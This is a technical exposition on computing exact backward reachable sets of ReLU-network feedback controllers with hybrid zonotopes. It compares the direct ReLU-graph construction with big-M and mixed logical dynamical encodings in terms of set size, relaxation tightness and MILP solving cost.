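Lomuscio and Maganti warn that even small floating-point rounding errors can make a reachable output look unreachable. They therefore let the equations between layers be off by a small amount and cap the sum of these errors at 10⁻⁶ in most of their tests and 10⁻⁴ in problems with binary inputs. The loosened model allows slightly more behaviour than the real network has, so any error it introduces leads to a false alarm rather than a false proof of safety.

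## Can the precursor set be computed from the network directly?

The precursor set can be computed directly from the network, at least when the plant is linear. The graph of a ReLU (the set of its input-output pairs) consists of two line segments, which a hybrid zonotope can describe exactly. Zhang and colleagues take one copy of this graph for each neuron, join the copies into a graph set for the whole network, and obtain the precursor set with one further intersection. The size of the result grows linearly with the number of neurons, whereas an earlier exact construction with hybrid zonotopes grew exponentially.

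### One neuron as two line segments

Suppose a neuron's input v lies between −α and β, with α and β both positive. When the neuron is off, the pair (v, y) lies on the segment from (−α, 0) to (0, 0). When it is on, the pair lies on the segment from (0, 0) to (β, β). Each segment alone is a zonotope with one generator. Zhang and colleagues combine them into one hybrid zonotope:

v = β/2 − (α/2)ξ₁ − (β/2)ξ₂ − (α/2)ξᵇ

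y = β/2 − (β/2)ξ₂

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + ξᵇ = 1

ξ₂ + ξ₄ − ξᵇ = 1

The corresponding matrices are as follows, with semicolons between rows.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Gᶜ | [−α/2, −β/2, 0, 0; 0, −β/2, 0, 0] |
| Gᵇ | [−α/2; 0] |
| c | [β/2; β/2] |
| Aᶜ | [1, 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0, 1] |
| Aᵇ | [1; −1] |
| b | [1; 1] |

If ξᵇ = 1, the second equation becomes ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, so both factors must equal 1 and y = 0. The first becomes ξ₁ + ξ₃ = 0, which lets ξ₁ take any value in [−1, 1]. Then v = −(α/2)(1 + ξ₁) covers [−α, 0], which together with y = 0 gives the "off" segment.

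If ξᵇ = −1, the first equation gives ξ₁ = 1, and the second leaves ξ₂ free. Then v and y both equal (β/2)(1 − ξ₂), which covers [0, β], so these points form the "on" segment.

The size is (4, 1, 2), meaning four continuous generators, one binary generator and two equations. Zhang and colleagues used the general formula for a union without simplifying it in their March 2023 preprint, and needed six continuous generators and four equations. That version holds the factor of the unused segment at 0, which takes two equations, one to stop it from rising and one to stop it from falling. The final version holds the factor at 1 instead, which takes only one equation because no factor can exceed 1.

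The constants α and β have the same role as −l and u in the big-M encoding, and the similarity goes further. If we set δ = (1 − ξᵇ)/2, the upper limit of 1 on each continuous factor gives one of the four big-M inequalities:

| Limit | Resulting inequality |
|---|---|
| ξ₁ ≤ 1 | y ≤ v + α(1 − δ) |
| ξ₂ ≤ 1 | y ≥ 0 |
| ξ₃ ≤ 1 | y ≥ v |
| ξ₄ ≤ 1 | y ≤ βδ |

This also works for values of δ between 0 and 1, so both descriptions have the same convex relaxation, the triangle with corners (−α, 0), (0, 0) and (β, β). The "direct" construction is therefore a compact form of the big-M encoding of each neuron, although Zhang and colleagues derived it from a picture of two segments.

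### From one neuron to the whole network

Algorithm 1 of Zhang and colleagues builds the graph set of the network, which contains every pair (x, π(x)) with x in the domain X. In the notation of the big-M encoding, layer k has weights W_k, biases b_k and n_k neurons. The algorithm starts with X as the first layer's input set and repeats four steps for each hidden layer.

1. Apply the weights and biases to the previous layer's output set. This gives the set of possible inputs to the neurons of layer k and adds nothing to the size.
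2. Take the Cartesian product of n_k copies of the ReLU graph, and reorder the coordinates so that all the neuron inputs come first and all the outputs second.
3. Intersect this product with the set from step 1, matching only the neuron inputs. This keeps the combinations of inputs that the previous layer can produce, together with their outputs.
4. Drop the neuron inputs and pass the outputs to the next layer.

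After the last hidden layer, the algorithm applies the output weights and puts the original state x back beside the control input. It can do this because projecting out the coordinates of x removed rows from the generator matrices but left the equations and factors unchanged, including the factors that describe x.

These retained factors keep each state paired with its own control input. In the one-neuron loop with domain [−4, 4], for instance, the state is x = 4ξ₀, and the same ξ₀ appears in the equation for the neuron's input. If we described the state with a new, unrelated factor, the set would also contain the pair x = 4 and u = 0, although the controller gives u = −4.5 at that state. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, call this property the memory of zonotopes.

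Layer k adds 4n_k continuous generators, n_k binary generators and 2n_k equations from the ReLU graphs. Matching the neuron inputs adds another n_k equations. For a network with N hidden neurons, the graph set therefore has the size

(n_g,X + 4N, n_b,X + N, n_c,X + 3N)

The layers affect the size of the graph set only through their total number of neurons. For example, a network with one layer of 15 neurons and one with three layers of 5 produce graph sets of equal size.

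The algorithm takes α and β as inputs, and the user must ensure that every neuron's input stays between −α and β. Any state that violates this disappears from the graph set, as it does with a wrong big-M constant. Zhang and colleagues use one pair of constants for the whole network, with α = β = 400 in the cart example. The construction works equally well with separate constants for each neuron, so bounds from interval propagation or linear programming can replace the shared pair.

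The printed algorithm appears to contain two misprints that matter for implementation. The reordering matrix puts the outputs before the inputs, but step 3 needs the inputs first. The last line is correct only if the domain's factors come first in the final description, but the usual intersection formula puts them last.

### The closed formula for the precursor set

For a linear plant, the next state is Ax + Bu, which is the matrix [A B] applied to the pair (x, u). The graph set already contains exactly the pairs that the controller allows. Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues keeps the pairs that this matrix sends into the target T, and then projects them onto x. In the set operations introduced earlier, with H for the graph set, it is

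P(T) = [I 0](H ∩_[A B] T)

Written out, the components of the precursor set are these:

| Component | Value for P(T) |
|---|---|
| Gᶜ | [first n rows of Gᶜ_H, 0] |
| Gᵇ | [first n rows of Gᵇ_H, 0] |
| c | First n rows of c_H |
| Aᶜ | [Aᶜ_H, 0; 0, Aᶜ_T; [A B]Gᶜ_H, −Gᶜ_T] |
| Aᵇ | [Aᵇ_H, 0; 0, Aᵇ_T; [A B]Gᵇ_H, −Gᵇ_T] |
| b | [b_H; b_T; c_T − [A B]c_H] |

The first block of equations sets u to the network's output for x, the second describes the target, and the third requires the next state to equal a point in the target. The proof uses the same two-way argument as for the MLD identity.

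The one-neuron loop, x⁺ = x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1), shows the formula at work. On the domain [−4, 4], the neuron's input lies in [−5, 3], so α = 5 and β = 3. The state is x = 4ξ₀, and the control input is −1.5y = −2.25 + 2.25ξ₂. Besides the two equations of the ReLU graph, the graph set has one that sets the neuron's input equal to x − 1:

1.5 − 2.5ξ₁ − 1.5ξ₂ − 2.5ξᵇ = 4ξ₀ − 1

For the target [0, 0.5], written as 0.25 + 0.25ξ₅, the theorem adds

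4ξ₀ − 2.25 + 2.25ξ₂ = 0.25 + 0.25ξ₅

If ξᵇ = 1, then ξ₂ = 1 and the last equation reduces to x = 0.25 + 0.25ξ₅, so x ranges over [0, 0.5]. If ξᵇ = −1, the neuron's output is x − 1 and the last equation becomes 1.5 − 0.5x = 0.25 + 0.25ξ₅, so x ranges over [2, 3]. These are the two intervals from the hand calculation. The description has size (6, 1, 4), compared with (2, 1, 1) for the hand-written version.

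Repeating the step t times with the same graph set H gives a set of size

n_g = n_g,T + t(n_g,X + 4N)

n_b = n_b,T + t(n_b,X + N)

n_c = n_c,T + t(n_c,X + 3N + n)

For the cart, the domain and the target are two-dimensional boxes, so each has two generators and no equations. N is 17, because limiting the push to [−1, 1] adds two neurons to the network's 15.

| Stage | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
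|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After the layer of 10 neurons | 42 | 10 | 30 |
| After the layer of 5 neurons | 62 | 15 | 45 |
| After the two clipping neurons (graph set) | 70 | 17 | 51 |
| Precursor set, one step back | 72 | 17 | 53 |
| Precursor set, five steps back | 352 | 85 | 265 |

Zhang and colleagues report exactly the sizes in the last row. With the preprint's untrimmed ReLU graph, that row would have been 522, 85 and 435. Their second example, a ground robot with four state variables and two control inputs, also fits the formulas. Clipping two inputs takes four neurons, so N = 19, and the size five steps back is (404, 95, 305).

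### The same counts from three parallelograms

Ortiz and colleagues obtain the same ReLU graph from a different geometric construction. They assume that the neuron's input lies in [−a, a] and draw a parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). Two shifted copies touch the original along its lower edges. The copy centred at (−a, −a/2) shares only the "off" segment with the original, and the copy centred at (a, a/2) shares only the "on" segment.

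The two copies differ only in their centres, so their union can be described with one binary generator, (a, a/2), and no equations. Intersecting this union with the original parallelogram gives the ReLU graph. The union and the parallelogram each contribute two continuous generators, and matching their two coordinates adds two equations, so the size is again (4, 1, 2).

Zhang and colleagues call the two formulations similar, and they are the same when α = β = a. If we combine the equations, then reorder the factors of one formulation and change some of their signs, we get the other. The only real difference is having a separate α and β, which helps when a neuron's input range is lopsided.

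The representation theorem of Ortiz and colleagues gives 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations for a whole network with N hidden neurons. The theorem omits the generators of the input box, but their examples include them. For instance, a network with two inputs and 40 hidden neurons has 2 + 4 × 40 = 162 continuous generators, 40 binary generators and 120 equations. With the input box included, the count matches that of Algorithm 1.

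Ortiz and colleagues used the graph set to compute forward reachable sets. If F is the graph set and R the current set of states, the next set is

Suc(R) = [A B](F ∩_[I 0] R)

The backward formula is the same as the forward one with the two matrices exchanged. Going forward, we restrict the state and read off where [A B] sends it, while going backward, we restrict where [A B] sends the state and read off the state itself. The same graph set therefore works in both directions. Ortiz and colleagues point out that it can also be used for many starting sets, provided they all lie inside the box it was built for.

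### Why the first construction grew exponentially

Describing a ReLU network with hybrid zonotopes is a slightly older idea. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu pushed a set of states forward through the network one neuron at a time. For each neuron, they first solved MILPs to find the range of its input. If the input could have either sign, they split the current set by that sign, set the neuron's value to zero in the negative part, and took the union of the two parts.

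Cutting the set doubles its description, because both parts contain all the factors and equations of the original set. Their union keeps both copies and adds one binary factor to select between them, so a set with n_b binary generators ends up with 2n_b + 1. Starting from none, the set has 1, 3 and then 7 binary generators after the first three neurons, and 2^N − 1 after N neurons. The 15 neurons of the cart's network would produce 32,767 binary generators, compared with 15 in Algorithm 1. Most of them are unnecessary, because 15 binary factors are enough to distinguish all the on-off patterns.

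Zhang and Xu say the number of continuous generators grows on the order of 4^N. That looks too low, since their Algorithm 2 multiplies the number by at least six for each neuron that switches. All these figures are worst cases. Neurons that never switch add no generators, and Zhang and Xu proposed ways to simplify the sets with some loss of accuracy.

Algorithm 1 avoids the doubling because it never cuts the set of states. Each neuron's two cases exist only inside its small ReLU graph, and the set of states enters the intersection once. Zhang and colleagues used the earlier work's simplification rules to reduce the ReLU graph from six continuous generators to four.

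### What the construction keeps from hybrid systems

Zhang and colleagues write that the precursor formula for MLD systems inspired their Theorem 2. The link is closer than this suggests. For a linear plant with a network controller, the state-update set Φ contains the pairs (x, Ax + Bπ(x)), and we get it from the graph set by a linear map:

Φ = [I 0; A B]H

Substituting this Φ into the MLD formula, Pre(T) = [I 0](Φ ∩_[0 I] T), gives the matrices of Theorem 2 entry by entry. So the theorem uses the same identity and differs only in how we build Φ. In the MLD version, we start with a box of auxiliary variables and cut it once for each inequality, whereas here we assemble ReLU graphs that already satisfy those inequalities.

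Zhang and colleagues believe that Theorem 2 is the first result to give the exact precursor set of a loop with a linear plant and a network controller. It may well be the first explicit formula for such loops, but anyone who had combined the older MLD identity with the big-M encoding could already have computed the same set.

The direct construction also inherits the identity's restriction to trajectories that stay inside X.

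The formula requires a linear plant, because only then does the matrix [A B] describe the next state. For other plants, Siefert and colleagues join the controller's graph set to a separate set that describes the plant. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) take the same approach for nonlinear plants in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*. They enclose the plant's function in a hybrid zonotope of triples (x, u, x⁺), match its x and u to the controller's graph set, and match its x⁺ to the target. With n state variables and m control inputs, this takes 2n + m matching equations, whereas the linear formula takes n. For plants of the form g(x) + Bu, a shorter version takes 2n.

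The result is an over-approximation because a set with flat faces can't match a curved function exactly. This enclosure is the only inexact step in their proof. If a plant switches between linear updates and its MLD model is exact, its set of triples is also exact, and the same steps give the exact precursor set of the closed loop. Such a loop needs MLD inequalities for the plant's switches, but we can still use the compact ReLU graphs for the network.

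The follow-up also replaces the ReLU with other activation functions. A parametric ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope a instead of setting them to zero, so its "off" segment runs from (−α, −aα) to (0, 0). This changes one entry in Gᶜ and one in Gᵇ, both from 0 to −aα/2, and the size remains (4, 1, 2). Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent have curved graphs, so the controller's graph set also becomes an over-approximation.

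## How much larger does the big-M route make the result?

A careful big-M conversion produces a precursor set of exactly the same size as the direct construction. A mechanical conversion can nearly double the number of equations and add about 70 percent more continuous generators. Neither conversion adds binary generators, which cause the exponential growth in the worst case.

### What Remark 3 claims

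Zhang and colleagues discuss the big-M route briefly in Remark 3 of their letter. They accept that the MLD method might also work for neural feedback loops, but object that the conversion adds auxiliary variables and results in "a more complex hybrid zonotope representation than Theorem 2", their own formula.

They give no count, so the comparison below is calculated from the published size rules and is not itself a published result. The figures for the direct construction can be checked against the sizes that Zhang and colleagues report for their two examples.

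The increase depends on the choice of big-M model, because the same ReLU network has several correct ones. They all have the same auxiliary variables but different numbers of inequalities.

### The size per neuron

In a network with N hidden neurons, each neuron has an input v between −α and β and an output y = ReLU(v). In every big-M model, the auxiliary variables y and δ add N continuous and N binary generators. Each inequality adds one equation and one more continuous generator, whose factor measures the slack (the gap between the inequality's two sides).

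The usual big-M encoding has four inequalities per neuron, which gives N + 4N = 5N continuous generators and 4N equations. The general MLD rules have six inequalities per neuron, which gives 7N continuous generators and 6N equations.

We can also reduce the four inequalities per neuron to three. The MLD method starts from a bounded set W that contains all the auxiliary variables, so the modeller already has to choose a range for y. The output of a ReLU with input at most β lies between 0 and β. If we choose [0, β] as the range, the inequality y ≥ 0 always holds and we can delete it. The counts then fall to 4N and 3N.

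| Construction | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4N | N | 3N |
| Big-M with four inequalities | 5N | N | 4N |
| General MLD rules with six inequalities | 7N | N | 6N |
| Big-M with three inequalities | 4N | N | 3N |

These are the network's contributions for one step back. Each step also adds the domain's generators and equations, plus one equation per state variable to match the next state to the target. These additions are the same in every row.

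The deleted inequality, y ≥ 0, did little. If y = β/2 + (β/2)η, where η is the factor for y, the half-space formula adds a new factor s and the slack equation s = η. The four-inequality model therefore contains, for every neuron, an exact copy of one factor and an equation that sets the two equal.

Automatic simplification might not catch this. *Hybrid zonotopes* includes a test that removes an inequality if its slack is strictly positive throughout the set. The slack of y ≥ 0 is zero whenever the neuron is off, so the test would keep the inequality, and the modeller has to remove it by hand. (The printed test also appears to have a sign error. It looks for a slack factor of at least 1, but in the paper's own half-space formula a violated inequality has a factor below −1.)

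### The cart and the ground robot

The cart's network has 17 neurons, including the two that clip the push. The domain and target are boxes with two generators each. Five steps back, the four-inequality model has 2 + 5 × (2 + 5 × 17) = 437 continuous generators and 5 × (4 × 17 + 2) = 350 equations. The table gives sizes as (continuous generators, binary generators, equations). It also includes the ground robot from the same letter, which has a 19-neuron network and four state variables.

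| Construction | Cart, five steps back | Ground robot, five steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, as published | (352, 85, 265) | (404, 95, 305) |
| Big-M with four inequalities | (437, 85, 350) | (499, 95, 400) |
| General MLD rules with six inequalities | (607, 85, 520) | (689, 95, 590) |
| Big-M with three inequalities | (352, 85, 265) | (404, 95, 305) |

For the cart, the usual big-M encoding therefore needs 24 percent more continuous generators and 32 percent more equations than the direct construction. The general MLD rules need 72 percent more continuous generators and 96 percent more equations. These percentages barely change with the number of steps, because each method adds the same number of generators and equations at every step.

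A safety check solves a slightly larger problem because it also includes the starting set. For the cart's fifth step, the direct construction gives an MILP with 354 continuous variables, 85 binary variables and 267 equations. The general MLD rules give one with 609 continuous variables, the same number of binary variables and 522 equations.

### Why the sizes can be equal

The tie follows from the algebra of a single neuron. The binary variable δ selects which of the two non-negative quantities y and y − v may be positive:

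0 ≤ y ≤ βδ

0 ≤ y − v ≤ α(1 − δ)

These are the four big-M inequalities, grouped in pairs. The direct construction contains the same conditions with δ = (1 − ξᵇ)/2, so each of its four continuous factors matches a variable or a slack in the three-inequality model:

| Quantity | In the direct construction | In the three-inequality model |
|---|---|---|
| y | (β/2)(1 − ξ₂) | The auxiliary variable y itself |
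| y − v | (α/2)(1 − ξ₃) | Slack of y ≥ v |
| α(1 − δ) − (y − v) | (α/2)(1 − ξ₁) | Slack of y ≤ v + α(1 − δ) |
| βδ − y | (β/2)(1 − ξ₄) | Slack of y ≤ βδ |

Both descriptions therefore use four continuous factors for the same four quantities, and they have the same number of equations. The direct construction has two equations inside each ReLU graph and one that connects the neuron's input to the previous layer, while the big-M model has one for each of its three inequalities.

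The one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) on the domain [−4, 4] shows that these are the same equations. Here α = 5, β = 3 and x = 4ξ₀, and the direct construction gave

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + ξᵇ = 1

ξ₂ + ξ₄ − ξᵇ = 1

1.5 − 2.5ξ₁ − 1.5ξ₂ − 2.5ξᵇ = 4ξ₀ − 1

For the big-M model, write y = 1.5 + 1.5η and δ = 0.5 + 0.5ηᵇ, with slack factors s₁, s₂ and s₃. The half-space formula turns y ≥ v, y ≤ v + 5(1 − δ) and y ≤ 3δ into

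4ξ₀ − 1.5η + 4s₁ = −1.5

−4ξ₀ + 1.5η + 2.5ηᵇ + 4s₂ = −4

η − ηᵇ + s₃ = −1

We substitute η = −ξ₂, ηᵇ = −ξᵇ, s₃ = −ξ₄, s₁ = −0.375 − 0.625ξ₃ and s₂ = −0.375 − 0.625ξ₁. The equation for s₃ becomes ξ₂ + ξ₄ − ξᵇ = 1. The equation for s₂ becomes the one that sets the neuron's input to x − 1. Adding the equations for s₁ and s₂ gives ξ₁ + ξ₃ + ξᵇ = 1. The two systems are therefore equivalent.

The only difference is the scaling of s₁ and s₂. The half-space formula allows a slack of up to 8 in both inequalities, but the other constraints keep both slacks at or below 5. So those two factors only take values from −1 to 0.25, which doesn't change the set.

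For the target [0, 0.5], both routes produce a precursor set of size (6, 1, 4). The general MLD rules would give (9, 1, 7), as they did for x⁺ = 0.8|x|, which also contains a single ReLU.

This also settles the part of Remark 3 about auxiliary variables. The conversion adds one y and one δ per neuron to the variables of the network alone, but the direct construction also adds them, as the factors ξ₂ and ξᵇ. These factors don't need to be declared beforehand because they come with each ReLU graph.

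### Is there a smaller description of a neuron?

For a single ReLU graph, the direct construction's size of (4, 1, 2) is the smallest possible. The graph consists of two line segments that point in different directions, so a hybrid zonotope needs at least one binary factor to describe it. Changing a binary factor changes the right-hand sides of the equations but not the coefficients of the continuous factors. The equations for the two segments therefore cut the cube of continuous factors in parallel slices.

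If the equations left only one direction free, every slice would be a point or a line segment in that direction, and the two pieces could not point in different directions. So at least two directions must stay free. A single equation isn't enough. If it cuts through the inside of the cube, the slice extends in every free direction, so when its image is a line segment, every other piece is parallel to that segment. If it only touches the cube for both pieces, it selects the same face twice or two opposite faces, which are also parallel. We therefore need at least two equations and two free directions, and so at least four continuous factors.

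This minimum applies to one neuron in isolation. A whole precursor set can have a much smaller description than either route produces, such as the hand-written description for the one-neuron loop.

### Other direct constructions are larger

Building the set from ReLU graphs can still give a large result. With the untrimmed ReLU graph from the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, a network contributes 6N continuous generators, N binary generators and 5N equations. For the cart, this gives a result of (522, 85, 435), which is larger than the (437, 85, 350) from the usual big-M encoding.

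Remark 3 compares the later, simplified version of the direct construction with an unsimplified big-M model. The two are the same size when both are simplified, and the usual four-inequality big-M model is smaller when neither is.

Siefert and colleagues provide another formula, which starts from the graph and covers any union of polytopes whose corners are known. Each corner gets a weight between 0 and 1, and each polytope gets a binary variable. The weights must add to 1, exactly one polytope must be selected, and only corners of the selected polytope may have a positive weight. With K polytopes and c corners in total, the size is (2c, K, c + 2).

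This formula was developed for piecewise approximations of curved functions, where neighbouring pieces share corners. A ReLU graph has two segments and three corners, (−α, 0), (0, 0) and (β, β), so the formula gives (6, 2, 5). A network built this way would add 6N continuous generators, 2N binary generators and 6N equations. For the cart, the result would be (522, 170, 520). This construction has twice as many binary generators as any of the big-M models, even though it never passes through an MLD system.

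### Do the two routes have the same relaxation?

Two descriptions of the same size can still behave differently in a solver, because branch and bound usually discards more cases when the convex relaxation is tighter. Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, point out that two descriptions of the same set can have different relaxations. They call a description sharp if its relaxation is the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

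For one neuron, we can find the relaxation by eliminating δ. The two inequalities that contain it are y ≤ βδ and y ≤ v + α(1 − δ). Multiplying the one with βδ by α, multiplying the other by β and adding them gives

(α + β)y ≤ β(v + α)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, this describes the triangle with corners (−α, 0), (0, 0) and (β, β). The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU graph, so the description is sharp. The calculation uses only the four big-M inequalities, so it also holds for the direct construction and the three-inequality model with the same α and β.

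With equal bounds, the direct and big-M precursor sets also have the same relaxation for the whole network. This is because the two encodings put the same conditions on each neuron for every value of δ between 0 and 1, and the layers are connected by linear equations.

That shared relaxation is often loose, because intersections usually destroy sharpness. Glunt and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to imitate a hilly test function on a square. They then selected the points where the network's output was at least 0.5. These points covered only part of the square, but the relaxation of the set was the entire square. A precursor set is also formed by an intersection, in this case with the target, and neither direct nor big-M encoding prevents this effect.

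The general MLD rules are worse in this respect too. Their lower bounds on the output, y ≥ −αδ and y ≥ v − β(1 − δ), allow negative outputs when δ is a fraction. With α = β = 1, for example, δ = 0.5 permits y = −0.5 at v = 0. The relaxation for these values of α and β is a quadrilateral with corners (−1, 0), (−1/3, −2/3), (1/3, −1/3) and (1, 1). Its area is 4/3, compared with 1/2 for the triangle.

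In the one-neuron loop, the exact precursor set of [0, 0.5] has a total length of 1.5. The direct construction and the usual big-M encoding both relax it to [0, 3]. The general rules relax it to [−2.4, 3.75], which is more than twice as long as [0, 3]. A mechanical conversion therefore gives the solver more equations and a looser starting point.

### The bounds can matter more than the encoding

All of these comparisons assume that both routes use the same bounds, which might not be true in practice. With the shared bounds of α = β = 400 in the cart example, the triangle allows any output between 0 and 200 at v = 0, although the true output is 0. With separate bounds for each neuron, either route could give a set of exactly the published size and a much tighter relaxation.

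Dropping neurons that never switch can also shrink the result more than changing the encoding does. If five of the cart's 17 neurons never switched, the usual four-inequality model of the other 12 would need 60 continuous generators, 12 binary generators and 48 equations per step. The published construction uses 68, 17 and 51 for all 17 neurons.

### When the plant switches as well

Remark 3 concerns linear plants, for which the direct formula applies unchanged. If the plant switches, the direct route must join the controller's graph set to a separate set for the plant, while the big-M route puts both into one MLD model.

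The earlier textbook system multiplies its state by 0.8 or −0.8 and has a 15-neuron network as its controller. With three inequalities per neuron instead of four, the combined model has 16 real variables, 16 binary variables and 6 + 45 = 51 inequalities. Including one generator for the domain, its state-update set has size (68, 16, 51).

If we build the plant's set and the graph set separately, the size is (70, 16, 53). The state then appears in both sets, the input has its own generator, and two equations have to match them. This time the big-M route has a tiny advantage.

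Remark 3 is therefore right about conversions that follow the general MLD rules, and about the usual four-inequality encoding when it is not simplified. But an MLD model need not be larger, since deleting one inequality per neuron removes the whole difference. Both routes use the same number of binary variables, one per neuron.

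## How hard are these sets to compute with, and what keeps them small?

Building a precursor set as a hybrid zonotope is fast, because it takes only matrix operations. Answering any question about the set is harder, because it requires solving a MILP with up to one binary variable per neuron and time step. In the published examples with small networks, both stages together take less than a second. For larger networks, researchers have tried to remove binary variables, make each MILP easier to solve, or give up exact sets.

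### Building a set and querying it

Zhang and colleagues timed the two stages separately on the cart and the ground robot. Both controllers had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, plus the neurons that clip the control input.

| | Cart | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Neurons, including clipping | 17 | 19 |
| Binary generators, five steps back | 85 | 95 |
| Time to build all five sets | 0.0452 s | 0.0116 s |
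| Time to solve all five MILPs | 0.639 s | 0.745 s |

Solving the MILPs took 14 times as long as building the sets for the cart and 64 times as long for the robot. The robot's sets are larger than the cart's but took a quarter of the time to build, so at this scale the building times probably reflect software overhead more than set size.

Each MILP tests whether the precursor set and the starting set share a point. It minimises the largest absolute value among the continuous factors, subject to the equations of both sets. Factors may not exceed 1 in absolute value, so the two sets overlap exactly when the minimum is at most 1. The solver can stop before finding the exact minimum, as soon as it has proved that the minimum is above 1 or has found a solution at or below 1.

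For the cart, Zhang and colleagues also ran the two linear-programming algorithms that raised the false alarm. BReach-LP took 1.23 seconds and ReBReach-LP took 11.7 seconds. Both produce boxes, which take almost no time to check for overlap, so their times should be compared with the exact method's total of 0.684 seconds. The exact method ran in MATLAB and the other two in Python with default settings, so its lead over BReach-LP, a factor of less than two, is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. Still, on a problem this small, computing an exact answer need not take longer than computing an approximate one.

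### How the MILPs scale

Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, report times for networks of up to 240 neurons. They train a network until its outputs avoid an unsafe region, and use Gurobi to check this every five iterations. The check works forwards, from a box of inputs to the set of possible outputs, but it uses the same ReLU graphs as the precursor formula, so it also has one binary variable per neuron.

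Correcting an unsafe network requires a measure of how unsafe it is. The measure used here is how far the input box would have to shrink before its image only just touched the unsafe region. A MILP gives the exact value, but its gradient is often zero or undefined, so training uses the convex relaxation and only the check uses the exact MILP. All the networks in the table have two inputs and two outputs.

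| Hidden layers | Neurons | Time per safety check | Time per training iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.004 s | 0.003 s |
| 60 | 60 | 0.026 s | 0.140 s |
| 120 | 120 | 0.101 s | 1.205 s |
| 240 | 240 | 0.317 s | 11.885 s |
| 120, 120 | 240 | 0.423 s | 11.755 s |
| 80, 80, 80 | 240 | 1.396 s | 11.832 s |

Doubling one layer from 120 to 240 neurons multiplies the number of on-off combinations by 2¹²⁰, but the check took only about three times as long. Chung and Kousik were surprised by this and suggest that Gurobi's internal optimisations may explain it. The small number of inputs probably helps too. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane, and 240 lines divide a plane into at most 28,921 regions. The other combinations never occur. With four inputs, the same layer could have about 137 million regions, and a precursor set several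 steps back combines the patterns of each step. The table is therefore encouraging for small systems, but we can't extrapolate from it to larger ones.

The last three networks all have 240 neurons, so their sets have the same representation complexity, but the check took more than four times as long with three layers as with one. Each time comes from a single check, so the exact ratio is unreliable. It makes sense that the check takes longer with more layers, though, because relaxations usually get looser from layer to layer, and Chung and Kousik used the same constant of 50 to bound every neuron's input.

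Chung and Kousik tested up to 240 neurons. At that size, computing the gradient took 97.9 percent of the training time, so the MILP wasn't the main bottleneck. The gradient computation requires inverting matrices and takes time proportional to the cube of their size. An earlier training method they used for comparison was much slower because its sets grow exponentially with the number of neurons. It took 1,598 seconds for 20 neurons and timed out at 30.

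The unsafe set can contribute more binary variables than the network. In another test, Chung and Kousik trained a controller with only three hidden neurons to keep a system inside a region made of two convex pieces. The unsafe set was everything outside that region, and it had 22 binary generators.

### Removing redundant parts

The safest way to shrink a description is to remove the parts that make no difference to the set. For example, nine of the ten binary factors in the ten-step precursor set of x⁺ = 0.8|x| never change, so we can replace them with constants. If two binary factors always agree, one can replace the other. Removing an inequality that the rest of the description already implies saves one continuous generator and one equation.

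Glunt and colleagues report a large reduction of this kind for the set they cut from their 20-neuron network. Applying the procedure from Bird's thesis reduced the set's size from (83, 20, 71) to (21, 5, 14) and the number of binary combinations from 1,048,576 to 32. That set covers only part of the domain, and many neurons probably never switch there. A precursor set also covers only part of the domain, so similar reductions may be possible, but they aren't guaranteed. In Bird's thesis, simplifying the state-update set removed no binary generators from the robust precursor sets.

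To prove that a binary factor is redundant because it always equals 1, we have to show that the set contains no point where it equals −1. This emptiness test requires solving a MILP. With 85 binary factors, simplification could require dozens of MILPs, while the safety check needs only one per time step. Simplification therefore makes most sense for sets that will be used many times, such as the state-update set.

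We can avoid some of this work by computing pre-activation bounds before building the set, because neurons that never switch then add no binary variables. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for a system of two carts. They used two recurrent networks, whose neurons also receive outputs from the previous time step. One network, with 4 hidden units, modelled the carts, and the other, with 8, controlled them. Over the four transitions from the first state to the fifth, the 12 hidden units are evaluated 48 times, but the ReLU could switch in only 9 of those evaluations. The exact set of possible fifth states therefore needed only 9 binary variables for the two networks.

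The bounds came from CROWN, which doesn't solve any MILPs. They are valid, so the resulting set is still exact.

That small number depends on the starting set, a box with sides of 0.5 and 0.25. A precursor calculation normally has to cover the whole domain, where more neurons can switch. Zhang and Xu therefore recommend forward analysis for proving safety, and backward analysis for finding the dangerous starting states if the proof fails. When they computed a backward set for the two carts, they looked only for dangerous states inside the starting box. This keeps the number of unstable neurons low, but a starting box outside the original one requires a new calculation.

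### Replacing neurons with triangles

If exact methods leave too many binary variables, we can replace the graphs of some unstable neurons with their triangle relaxations. Relaxing a neuron removes its binary variable but also allows outputs that the neuron wouldn't produce in the real network.

Relaxing every neuron turns the safety check into a linear program. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. The relaxation would probably work badly with the very loose bounds they used for the cart.

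Zhang and Xu instead relax only the neurons whose triangles are small. A neuron whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 has a triangle of area |l|·u/2. They compute this area for every unstable neuron in every layer and time step, keep a user-chosen number of neurons with the largest areas exact, and relax the rest. For example, an input range of −5 to 3 gives an area of 7.5, and a range of −0.1 to 6 gives an area of 0.3, so they would relax the second neuron first.

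The area is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost, because it doesn't reflect how strongly the neuron affects later layers. A small triangle can cause a large loss of accuracy if the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by a large weight.

Relaxation doesn't make the description shorter. According to their size formulas, relaxing a neuron replaces one binary generator with one continuous generator and leaves the number of equations the same. The cart's precursor set one step back, for example, has size (72, 17, 53). If we kept 5 of the 17 neurons exact, the size would be (84, 5, 53). There would still be 89 generators in total, but the number of binary combinations would fall from 131,072 to 32.

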